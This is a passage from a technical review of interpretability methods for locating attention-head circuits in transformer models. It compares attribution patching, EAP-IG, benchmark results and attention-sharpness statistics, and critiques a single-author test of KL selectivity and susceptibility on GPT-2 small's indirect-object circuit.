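where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. The same three runs supply the terms for every edge, and each score then takes one dot product. A search over all 12.9 million pairs of heads in the 80-layer model, which would take thousands of GPU-hours by patching, becomes practical as an estimate.

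Scores can also cancel when they are summed over token positions. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues ranked the edges of GPT-2 small on IOI with and without cancellation, and 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Repeating one ranking on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Head scores summed over positions could have the same problem. Taking absolute values before summing avoids it.

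Integrated gradients reduce the error from saturation by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values. In the toy model, we take the gradient with respect to $b$ at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The average is 0.396, and multiplying it by the change of 10 gives 3.96, almost exactly head B's true effect. Most of the average comes from the points near zero, where the name mover's attention is split between the two names.

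The common version for edges, EAP-IG-inputs, mixes the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each mixture, typically with five steps. EAP-IG-activations instead interpolates the activations inside the model, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as its default, so a researcher considering an attention statistic to save effort also has ready-made software as an alternative.

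### Results on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that compares such methods on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks the edges or components of a model. The benchmark then keeps a growing share of them, from 0.1% upwards, and replaces the rest with their values from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

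$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known IOI circuit, which allows them to compute an AUC for its edges.

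| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Gemma-2 2B, IOI | Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | Mean CMD, all 11 model-task pairs | AUC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
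| Attribution patching on components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Information flow routes is the method in the benchmark closest to a forward-pass statistic. It keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles another's input, without using gradients or interventions. On CMD it does much worse than EAP, and in three of the 11 model-task pairs it does worse than choosing edges at random. On the known circuit, however, it matches EAP-IG. Its similarity scores can apparently identify the edges of a small, purpose-built circuit but are a poor guide to the behaviour of ordinary models. The method doesn't use how sharp attention is or where it goes, so its weak results are only indirect evidence about those statistics.

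MIB doesn't directly measure how well a method agrees with patching one head at a time. Exact patching of each edge scores badly on Qwen-2.5, although it is what EAP tries to approximate. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to use fewer examples for the exact method, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Circuits built from whole components score poorly partly because each component adds all of its outgoing edges. EAP's low CMD is therefore weak evidence of how well attribution patching ranks individual heads.

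Newer methods have mostly improved on the benchmark's other metric, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the faithfulness curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight methods from three teams. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a combination of several methods reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs, while CMD stayed at 0.03. But a circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of only about 1. Circuits score higher when they leave out components that work against the correct answer, even if their logit difference then exceeds the full model's.

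This affects the most recent results too. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends the benchmark to MIB+, which adds four tasks on subject-verb agreement and finer units such as single MLP neurons. It also introduces a method that learns its scores by training. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a preprint with a competing method, most of the Matryoshka method's lead in CPR on MIB comes from overshoot, the part of the curve above 1.

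*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) modifies the backward pass to account for attention scores that compensate for each other. Its method, GIM, leads on CPR but only equals EAP-IG on CMD. In the Greater-Than comparison of heads, GIM's top-five overlap with activation patching was 68.2%, compared with 69.7% for plain attribution patching. The lower agreement may not be a flaw, because GIM is designed to capture joint effects that patching one head at a time can miss. The multi-step second-order correction has a better record on CPR and CMD. It beat EAP and EAP-IG on both metrics in five of six settings, with IOI on Gemma-2 2B as the main exception.

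Integrated gradients can still fail badly when the circuit has to be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges by patching and removes those that make little difference. The preprint covers models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be comparably faithful. A researcher who only wants candidates to patch may accept a list several times too long, but shouldn't treat it as the circuit itself.

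### When a backward pass is expensive or unavailable

The usual estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass comes from training, where about half of the backward pass's compute goes into gradients for the weights. Attribution patching needs gradients only for the activations, so software that skips the weight gradients can reduce its total compute from about four forward passes to about three.

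Memory is more of a constraint, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from every layer. As a rough estimate, a standard layer has to keep 16 vectors of the residual stream's width for each token. For an 80-layer model with a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, that comes to

$$16 \times 8{,}192 \times 80 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 21 \text{ MB per token}$$

Storing the activations for a 100-token prompt takes about 2 GB, which is small compared with the 140 GB that 70 billion weights occupy at the same precision. An 8,192-token prompt takes about 172 GB. Storing only the residual stream at each layer and recomputing the rest during the backward pass reduces this to roughly 13 GB, but adds about one forward pass of computation. Long prompts therefore make gradients less convenient but seldom rule them out on hardware that can already run the model.

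Gradients are not always available for quantised models, which store weights in four or eight bits. Gradients can pass through frozen low-precision weights, and some fine-tuning software relies on this. If the model also rounds its activations, however, the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the researcher has to use an approximation. Many of the fastest kernels for quantised models also have no backward pass. A researcher whose machines can fit only the quantised version of a model may therefore be limited to forward passes.

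Software for serving models is often forward-only too. A researcher who has the weights can load the model into another library to compute gradients, but would often have to do the same to read attention patterns, since serving software rarely returns them. Someone with access only through a company's API usually gets neither. Attention statistics therefore have an advantage only where the software exposes the model's internals but can't differentiate through them.

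Attention statistics may also help when the outcome has no useful gradient, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests. Activation patching still works there, but each patched run has to generate a whole program, so even a rough shortlist of heads could save a lot of compute. A researcher could instead take the gradient of the probability of one known correct program, although that measures a somewhat different behaviour.

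## Statistics of how sharply a head attends

Measuring how concentrated each head's attention is requires running the model but not taking gradients through it. Researchers were relating this concentration to a head's importance in 2019, three years before the IOI circuit was published. The intuition is that a head that puts most of its weight on one token is probably doing something specific, while one that spreads its weight evenly just averages information from all the tokens.

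### Confidence in translation models

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models whose encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, has 6 layers of 8 heads. They defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight at each token, averaged over all $T$ tokens in a set of sentences:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \max_{j} A_{ij}$$

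The maximum excludes the end-of-sentence marker, which isn't treated as a real token. A head with a confidence of 0.8 puts, on average, 80% of its weight on a single token, though not always the same one.

They compared confidence with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that RelP adapts, which they used to estimate how much each head contributes to the model's top prediction relative to the other heads in its layer. The two measures agreed "to a reasonable extent". The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which had low confidence although its function was quite specific. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head gave its largest weight to the rarest token in the sentence 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time (counting only sentences that contain a fairly rare token).

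The most confident heads were mostly positional heads, which put their largest attention weight on the token just before or just after the current one at least 90% of the time. Every positional head had a confidence above 0.8. These heads attend sharply on almost any sentence, so high confidence can reflect a fixed pattern unrelated to the task a researcher is studying.

Relevance propagation isn't an intervention, so Voita and colleagues also pruned heads by training an on-off gate for each one, with a penalty for every gate that stayed open. With only 4 of the 48 encoder heads left, the subtitle model lost 0.25 points of BLEU, a standard translation score. Pruning removed the heads with recognisable functions last. But the encoder kept training during the pruning, and some functions moved to other heads. The experiment is evidence that specialised heads matter in general, but it doesn't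 measure how removing one confident head affects the original model.

### Entropy as a pruning score

Confidence uses only the largest weight. Entropy uses all of them:

$$H(A_i) = -\sum_j A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally.

The usual pruning score comes from gradients instead. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) ranks heads by how sensitive the model's loss is to a mask on each head's output. This score is essentially attribution patching's estimate of the effect of zero-ablating the head, with the absolute value taken on each example.

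In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) tested entropy alone and combined with the gradient score. They pruned BERT, an older language model with 144 heads, and averaged its scores over eight language-understanding tasks. The unpruned model scored 86.80.

| Heads pruned | Random | Entropy only | Gradient only | Gradient and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.67 | 86.01 | 86.42 | 86.50 |
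| 30% | 79.59 | 73.64 | 84.47 | 85.20 |
| 50% | 69.82 | 66.44 | 79.50 | 81.43 |

The entropy-only column is hard to interpret because Choi and colleagues describe this baseline in two conflicting ways. They say it removes the most concentrated heads first, which is the opposite of what a screen for sharp heads would do. If so, the poor results at 30% and 50% suggest that sharp heads matter more than average. But they generally prune the heads with the lowest scores, and they label this baseline's score as one minus the entropy. That would remove the most diffuse heads first, and the same results would then be evidence against sharpness as a sign of importance.

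The combined score is less ambiguous because it favours keeping heads with a large gradient score or concentrated attention. It beats the gradient alone by 0.08, 0.73 and 1.93 points. However, Choi and colleagues tuned the balance between the two parts for each task and pruning level. This tuning may account for some of the gain, since a mixture that can rely almost entirely on the gradient will seldom do much worse than the gradient alone. This is modest evidence that entropy adds something to a gradient when the goal is to keep a model generally capable, which is different from finding the heads behind one behaviour.

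### KL selectivity and susceptibility

Fields derives his two measures of sharpness from a view of softmax as a compromise. Fix one query position that can see $n$ tokens with attention scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Suppose we want weights $\pi$ that make the average score as high as possible, but pay a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution $u$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_j \pi_j z_j - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_j \pi_j \log \frac{\pi_j}{1/n}$$

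KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to each $\pi_j$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the weights summing to one:

$$z_j - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \pi_j + \log n + 1\right) - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_j \propto e^{\beta z_j}$$

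This is softmax, and $\beta = 1$ gives the head's actual attention pattern. KL selectivity is the divergence at that solution:

$$\rho = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \log n - H(\pi)$$

So for a fixed number of tokens, KL selectivity measures the same thing as entropy, but rises as entropy falls. Fields says that the derivation is an interpretation and that nothing in a transformer's training imposes this trade-off. The derivation also holds for every softmax head, inside or outside a circuit. It makes KL a natural measure of sharpness but gives no reason to expect circuit heads to be sharp. Fields accepts that some heads may work well by attending to many tokens at once.

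Susceptibility is the rate at which $\rho$ changes when all the scores are scaled up or down. Since $\log \pi_j = \beta z_j - \log Z$, where $Z = \sum_j e^{\beta z_j}$, we can write $\rho = \log n + \beta \langle z \rangle - \log Z$, with $\langle z \rangle$ the average score under $\pi$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is $\langle z \rangle$, and the derivative of $\langle z \rangle$ is the variance of the scores, so

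$$\frac{d\rho}{d\beta} = \langle z \rangle + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(z) - \langle z \rangle = \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(z)$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is simply $\mathrm{Var}_\pi(z)$. The log weights then differ from the scores only by a constant, so their variance is the same and a researcher can compute it from the attention pattern alone. (Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, a single-author preprint, uses the same relation to study centred scores.) For the experiment on GPT-2 small, Fields divides by the square of $\log n$:

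$$\chi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(\log \pi)}{(\log n)^2}$$

The name is easy to confuse with the "susceptibilities" of *Structural Inference* (2025), which measure how a component responds to a small shift in the data distribution.

### Worked patterns over 15 tokens

In each of these patterns, the tokens not mentioned share the remaining weight equally.

| Attention pattern | KL selectivity | Susceptibility $\chi$ |
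|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 on one token | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 on one token | 1.68 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 on one token | 2.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.49 on each of two tokens | 1.88 | 0.09 |

In the pattern with 0.80 on one token, the log weight is −0.223 for that token and $\log(0.2/14) = -4.248$ for each of the others, a difference of 4.025. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is the product of their probabilities times the squared difference between them, so the variance of the log weight is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 4.025^2 = 2.59$. Dividing by $(\log 15)^2 = 7.33$ gives 0.35. With a variance of 2.59, making all the scores 10% larger should raise KL selectivity by about 0.26. The actual increase is 0.24, as the weight on the favoured token goes from 0.80 to 0.86.

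KL selectivity increases steadily as one token gains weight, but susceptibility rises and then falls. When attention is uniform, all the scores are equal, so scaling them doesn't change the weights. Scaling also has little effect once one token has a weight of 0.99, because very little weight is left to move. Susceptibility peaks at 0.36, when the token's weight is about 0.76.

This creates a problem for Fields's original prediction that a head would have high KL selectivity and low susceptibility when its circuit is active, and low values of both when it isn't. Among the patterns with a single favoured token, only the one that puts 0.99 on that token has both high selectivity and low susceptibility. The name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. If the other 14 tokens shared the rest equally, susceptibility would be 0.30, close to its peak. The rest is probably shared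 unevenly, which could change this number a lot. Still, an active head doesn't have to have low susceptibility, and Fields's later test on IOI prompts found shifts in susceptibility that the prediction hadn't implied.

Susceptibility isn't redundant, though. The pattern with two favoured tokens is slightly sharper than the one with 0.80 on a single token, but its susceptibility is only a quarter as large because the two tokens have equal scores. Low susceptibility can therefore mean that attention is diffuse, almost entirely on one token, or split equally among several.

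Very low susceptibility with nearly all the weight on one token also indicates that the softmax is saturated. Attribution patching tends to underestimate earlier heads when this happens. The two numbers might therefore help decide which gradient estimates to check by patching, even if they can't identify circuit heads by themselves.

### Sharp attention to the wrong token

KL selectivity, susceptibility and confidence don't depend on the order of the weights. A head that puts 0.80 on "Alice" scores the same on all three as one that puts 0.80 on "Bob" or "store", provided the other weights are the same apart from their order. So if a head attends to "Alice" in one prompt and equally sharply to "the" in another, none of the three will show the change.

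Choi and colleagues argue for entropy using BERT heads that the gradient score had pruned just as accuracy on a sentiment task dropped sharply. Some of these heads attended strongly to sentiment words. Their entropy term is meant to protect such heads, but it equally protects a head that attends just as sharply to a comma. The pruned heads looked valuable because of the words they attended to, which entropy doesn't measure.

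### Prompt length

KL selectivity can be at most $\log n$, which is 2.71 for 15 tokens and 6.91 for 1,000. A head that puts 0.80 of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly scores 1.68 on the short prompt and 5.03 on the long one. Dividing by $\log n$ narrows the gap, to 0.62 and 0.73. Susceptibility for the same head falls from 0.35 on the short prompt to 0.23 on the long one, even though Fields's formula already divides by $(\log n)^2$.

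That comparison holds the favoured token's weight fixed. If the scores stay in the same range instead, longer prompts make attention less sharp. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, then every weight satisfies

$$\pi_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

so each weight must shrink towards zero as tokens are added. They also show that the scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary are always bounded. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread $\delta$ averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. With a spread of 5.69, a head can put up to 0.95 of its weight on one of 15 tokens, but at most 0.23 on one of 1,000. Heads with the widest spreads can stay sharp for much longer.

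Fields suggests that a head whose KL selectivity grows in step with $\log n$ is robust, because it keeps focusing on a fixed number of tokens however long the prompt is. But the bound implies $\log(n\pi_j) \le \delta$ for every token, and KL selectivity is an average of these terms, so it can't grow past $\delta$ at any prompt length.

The practical solution is to compare heads on prompts of equal length, as Fields does, and at the same position. The third token in a prompt can attend to only three tokens, so its KL selectivity can't exceed 1.10. Averaging over all positions mixes values with different maximums.

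### Layer depth

Fields also expects attention to become more selective in deeper layers, whether or not a head belongs to the circuit, and calls this an unresolved confound. This confound matters for the IOI circuit because the circuit's heads are concentrated near the end of the model. The last three layers of GPT-2 small contain a quarter of all heads but half of the circuit's heads (13 of 26).

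Ranking the 144 heads by layer number alone, deepest first and with ties counted as half, gives an AUC of 0.68. Any attention statistic should beat this baseline, because a statistic that tracked only depth would look moderately successful despite containing no information about what any head does.

One remedy is to compare each head only with others in its own layer. Voita and colleagues computed relevance this way, and *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* normalises its gradient scores by layer. But this treats a layer where half the heads belong to the circuit, like layer 10 in GPT-2 small, the same as a layer with none.

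### The first token

Many heads put a large share of their weight on the first token regardless of the text, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. In a small Llama model run on 256 tokens of Dickens, Lee subtracts the mean score at each query position and finds that one head's score for the first token averages 6.1, compared with 1.5 for the current token. If all the other scores were equal, a centred score of 6.1 would give the first of 256 tokens about 64% of the weight.

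A sink makes a head look sharp even when the rest of its attention is diffuse. Consider two heads on a 15-token prompt:

| Attention weights | KL selectivity, all tokens | KL selectivity without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on the first token, 0.08 on "Alice", 0.02 spread over the rest | 2.28 | 1.63 |
| 0.90 on the first token, 0.10 spread over the rest | 2.12 | 0 |

The ordinary statistic is nearly the same for these heads. If we remove the first token's weight and rescale the others to sum to one, we see that only one of the heads gives "Alice" more weight than the other remaining tokens. Voita and colleagues similarly excluded the end-of-sentence marker when they took the maximum attention weight.

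The correction can also mislead. Both heads give only a tenth of their weight to tokens after the first, so even a clear preference for "Alice" may have little effect on either head's output. It is best to report the weight on the first token alongside the corrected statistic.

An inactive head can also have high KL selectivity because of sinks. If a head puts 0.99 of its weight on the first token whenever a prompt contains nothing relevant to its function, it has a KL selectivity of 2.63 and a susceptibility of 0.07, which is the pattern Fields predicted for an active head.

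### Equal entropy, different effects

The clearest direct comparison of sharpness with ablation is in a workshop paper, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables and doesn't process language. It has 18 layers, each with three heads that attend across the table's columns. The two synthetic tasks were to predict $ab + c$ from the three inputs and to predict the square of the sum of 50 inputs.

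They measured entropy divided by its maximum, so that 0 means all the weight is on one position and 1 means uniform attention. They computed it for each sample and then averaged, because averaging the attention patterns first would overstate the entropy. For example, a head that attends only to column 3 in one sample and only to column 7 in another has zero entropy both times, but its averaged pattern splits the weight evenly between the two columns.

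On the $ab + c$ task, Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had a normalised entropy of 0.22. Ablating Head 2 changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any other head at any layer, while ablating Head 0 had almost no effect. On the second task, the entropies were 0.22 for Head 0 and 0.24 for Head 2, and again only Head 2 had a large effect in the first layer.

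This comparison avoids most of the confounds because the two heads are in the same layer, process the same input, and attend over the same number of positions. No entropy cut-off could have separated them on the $ab + c$ task.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that selective attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their example shows that it isn't sufficient, but their other results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. Head 1's normalised entropy was at least 0.61 at all five layers for which they report it. Yet on the second task, ablating it in the last layer had an effect of 0.035 standard deviations, nearly half of Head 2's largest effect there. On the first task, patching Heads 0 and 1 in later layers restored about as much of the output as patching Head 2 did, although both heads attended broadly at most layers. With three heads per layer and two artificial tasks,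 the study is too small to show how often sharpness and ablation give different results. But a screen that kept only sharp heads could well have included Head 0 in the first layer and missed Head 1 altogether.

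## The test on the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small

Finding out how often sharpness and causal tests disagree requires scoring every head in a model whose circuit is already known. Fields did this in February 2026, using KL selectivity and susceptibility on the IOI circuit. Nobody else seems to have tested these two statistics against a circuit found by intervention, so the direct evidence comes from one single-author blog post that was not peer reviewed.

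### Prompts, scores and results

Fields wrote 50 IOI prompts, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to", and 50 control prompts with a third name in place of the repeated one, such as "After Mary and John sat down for dinner, Sarah gave a gift to". All 100 prompts are 15 tokens long. The control prompts shouldn't activate the circuit, since they contain no repeated name for it to rule out. Each of the 144 heads gets a score for how much its average KL selectivity $\rho$ differs between the two sets:

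$$\Delta\mathrm{KL} = \langle \rho \rangle_{\text{IOI}} - \langle \rho \rangle_{\text{control}}$$

The shift in susceptibility, $\Delta\chi$, is defined in the same way. Fields ranks the heads by the absolute value of this shift, so a head whose attention becomes more diffuse can rank as high as one whose attention becomes sharper.

For example, a head that puts 0.20 of its weight on each of the three names in a control prompt and spreads the rest evenly has a KL selectivity of 0.38. If it puts 0.59, the average for name movers, on "Alice" in an IOI prompt and again spreads the rest evenly, its KL selectivity is 0.95, so $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is 0.57. Its susceptibility also rises, from 0.11 to 0.30.

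Fields treats 23 heads as the circuit and the other 121 as non-circuit heads. Whether a circuit head shifted depended on its role:

| Class | Layers | Token where it acts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | "went" | None |
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | Second "Bob" | None |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Second "Bob" | None |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | Final "to" | Clear |
| Name mover | 9, 10 | Final "to" | Clear |
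| Negative name mover | 10, 11 | Final "to" | Clear |
| Backup name mover | 9, 10, 11 | Final "to" | Clear |

The three kinds of name mover became more selective on IOI prompts. The published post says the S-inhibition heads did too, but Fields's drafting notes describe the S-inhibition result as "mixed". Both descriptions could be right if some S-inhibition heads became more selective and others less.

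Most non-circuit heads barely shifted, but a few shifted strongly, including L9H4 and L10H3. Fields doesn't know what these heads do, but suggests that they respond to syntactic features of the prompts rather than to the IOI computation.

Fields then used a Mann-Whitney test to check whether circuit heads outrank non-circuit heads more often than expected by chance. The p-value was 0.0002 for $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ and below 0.0001 for $\Delta\chi$. The better result for $\Delta\chi$ is surprising because Fields's original prediction implied almost no shift in susceptibility. But a shift can still arise, as it does in the invented head above, where focusing on "Alice" moves the head closer to the peak of susceptibility.

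### What the p-values imply about accuracy

These p-values measure how surprising the rankings would be if the scores were unrelated to circuit membership. They don't directly measure how well the scores pick out circuit heads. Fields doesn't report an AUC, precision or recall, but we can estimate the AUC from the p-value, because the Mann-Whitney test is based on the same count of correctly ordered pairs. With $n_1 = 23$ circuit heads and $n_2 = 121$ others, random rankings would give an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of

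$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{145}{12 \times 23 \times 121}} \approx 0.066$$

A p-value of 0.0002 corresponds to 3.5 standard deviations above chance if the test was one-sided and 3.7 if it was two-sided. The AUC for $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ is therefore about 0.73 to 0.75. For $\Delta\chi$, the p-value implies only that the AUC is at least about 0.75.

A circuit head outranks a non-circuit head about three times out of four, which is clearly better than chance but still leaves many errors. The p-value is small partly because there are many heads to compare. Any AUC above 0.63 would have been significant at the 5% level. In a model with ten times as many heads of each kind, even an almost useless AUC of 0.55 would be significant.

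Two rankings with the same AUC can also give very different shortlists. If 11 of the 23 circuit heads rank first and the other 12 are spread evenly among the non-circuit heads, the AUC is 0.74 and the first 11 candidates are all correct. If 31 non-circuit heads rank first, followed by all 23 circuit heads, the AUC is again 0.74, but the first 31 candidates are all wrong.

The real ranking is probably in between. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the top 23 heads would include about nine circuit heads, compared with fewer than four in a random selection. Precision and recall would both be about 39%.

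Even the AUC of 0.74 is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.86 if we treat the heads as independent. But they aren't independent. Fields finds that heads with the same role tend to move together, so the 23 circuit heads provide less evidence than 23 independent observations would, and the true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones.

### Layer number does about as well

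In the table above, every class that shifted is in layers 7 to 11, and every class that didn't is in layers 0 to 6. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a head's role from the effect of its depth.

Ranking heads by layer number gives an AUC of 0.73 for the 23 heads that Fields probably used, almost the same as ranking them by $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$. A Mann-Whitney test on layer number would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.0006. Choosing all 24 heads in the last two layers would find nine circuit heads, about as many as the bell-curve estimate predicts among the top 23 heads by $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$.

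The drafting notes report a correlation of about 0.38 between layer and KL selectivity. Taking the difference between two prompt sets partly corrects for depth, since a head that is equally sharp in both sets scores zero in any layer. But the change in attention between the sets may also grow with depth. On IOI prompts, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about the repeated name at the final token, and every head in a later layer reads from the residual stream there. Many of these later heads could change their attention in response, even if their output doesn't affect the answer. This might also explain why the outliers L9H4 and L10H3 are both in late layers.

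A simple check would be to compare heads only within layers 7 to 11, which contain 17 of the circuit heads and 43 others. If circuit heads still shifted more than other heads in the same layer, depth wouldn't explain the result. Until someone does this, the experiment is weak evidence that $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ provides any information beyond a head's layer. $\Delta\chi$ may provide some, but Fields's p-value doesn't measure how much.

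### The early heads that did not shift

The six early heads in Fields's circuit matter causally, even though their statistics didn't change. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences where the position information was wrong. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads did. A screen based on $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ would probably miss the heads that supply most of this position information.

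Fields explains the lack of shift by saying that these heads track patterns and positions, and do the same job in both kinds of prompt. This is convincing for previous-token heads, which can attend to the preceding token whether or not a name is repeated. Duplicate-token heads fit the explanation less well, because a control prompt contains no earlier copy of the name to attend to.

Another explanation is that Fields measured these heads at the wrong token. The post doesn't specify the position, but it was most likely the final token, the only one that can attend to all 15. Measuring the duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "Bob", where they act, might reveal a shift that doesn't appear at the final token.

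It might also show nothing. The IOI example is 14 tokens long in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the fifteenth token is probably the beginning-of-text marker that interpretability software often adds. Heads often use this marker as an attention sink. A duplicate-token head that attends sharply to the first "Bob" in one prompt and to the marker in the other could have nearly the same KL selectivity in both.

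The AUC is an average over all the circuit heads, early and late. If the six early heads rank like typical non-circuit heads, an overall AUC of 0.74 implies an AUC of about 0.82 for the other 17. The statistic may therefore be much better at finding late heads that choose between names than the rest of the circuit, although depth could explain part of this difference too.

### Other prompts, other labels

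$\Delta\mathrm{KL}$ measures how a head responds to a change of prompt, so its value depends on which prompts are compared. Fields used three-name prompts as the reference, as Wang and colleagues did for their ablations, which is a sensible choice for predicting their results. Comparing "Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice gave a drink to" in the same sentence would be a valid contrast for activation patching, but not for $\Delta\mathrm{KL}$. A name mover would attend to "Alice" in one prompt and "Bob" in the other, probably with similar sharpness, so its score would be close to zero.

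The two example prompts in Fields's post differ in their opening word, their verb and the object given, as well as in the repetition, although the drafting notes describe the two prompt sets as matched except for the repetition. If these other differences aren't balanced across the sets, some heads may have shifted because of the wording. Comparing two groups of control prompts with different wording would show how much heads shift when no circuit is switching on or off.

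Fields also knew the circuit in advance. This matters less than it would for a trained classifier, because neither statistic has parameters fitted to the labels. But if Fields saw how the circuit heads behaved before choosing the third version of the prompts, the final p-values are too low.

A further problem is that sources disagree on how many heads are in the circuit. Wang and colleagues list 26 and Fields lists 23. Fields doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the shorter list omits the three heads Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy". These are L0H10, which attends to the first "Bob" but also to the tokens in between, and the induction heads L5H8 and L5H9, which attend only partly to the expected token. Other lists are shorter, such as the 18 heads that Haklay and colleagues use and the roughly 15 in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026).

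If Fields left out the fuzzy heads, they are among his 121 non-circuit heads. Assuming they rank near the middle, counting them as circuit heads would lower the AUC to about 0.71.

The eight backup name movers affect the result more, because they make up over a third of the 23. Their attention shifted clearly, so they probably raise the AUC, although they contribute little to the answer while the main name movers are working. Wang and colleagues also found that they behave quite differently from one another. Four closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names, L11H2 attends more to the first "Bob", and L9H7 attends to the second "Bob" and lowers its logit. A researcher who defined membership by ablating one head at a time in the intact model might count several of these as false positives. Their shifts show that a head's attention can respond strongly to the task even when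 its output has little effect on the answer.

### Correlations between heads

Fields also looked at whether pairs of heads vary together. For each prompt set, he computed the correlation between every two heads' KL selectivity across the 50 prompts. If both heads tend to be sharp on the same prompts and diffuse on the same prompts, their correlation is high. He then subtracted the control correlation from the IOI correlation:

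$$C_{\text{diff}}(a,b) = r_{\text{IOI}}(a,b) - r_{\text{control}}(a,b)$$

The subtraction is meant to remove relationships that exist regardless of the task, leaving those that appear when the circuit is active.

One non-circuit head, L8H1, stood out because the change in its correlation with a name mover was five standard deviations from zero. Fields suggests ablating or patching L8H1 to see whether Wang and colleagues missed a circuit head.

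There are 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs of heads, so some will look unusual by chance. But if $C_{\text{diff}}$ followed a normal distribution, we would expect only about 0.006 pairs to be more than five standard deviations from zero. So the number of pairs alone isn't enough to dismiss L8H1 as a chance result.

However, there is little reason to expect a normal distribution. Fields uses the standard deviation of $C_{\text{diff}}$ across all pairs, but some pairs are much noisier than others. Suppose the true correlation is 0.87 in both prompt sets for half of the pairs and zero in both for the other half. With 50 prompts in each set, sampling error alone would give $C_{\text{diff}}$ a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the first half and 0.20 in the second.

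The standard deviation across all pairs would be about 0.15, so the five-standard-deviation threshold would be roughly 0.73. For the noisier pairs, this is only 3.6 of their own standard deviations. There are about 5,100 such pairs, and we would expect one or two to cross the threshold by chance. A few unusual prompts could also distort a correlation computed from only 50 prompts.

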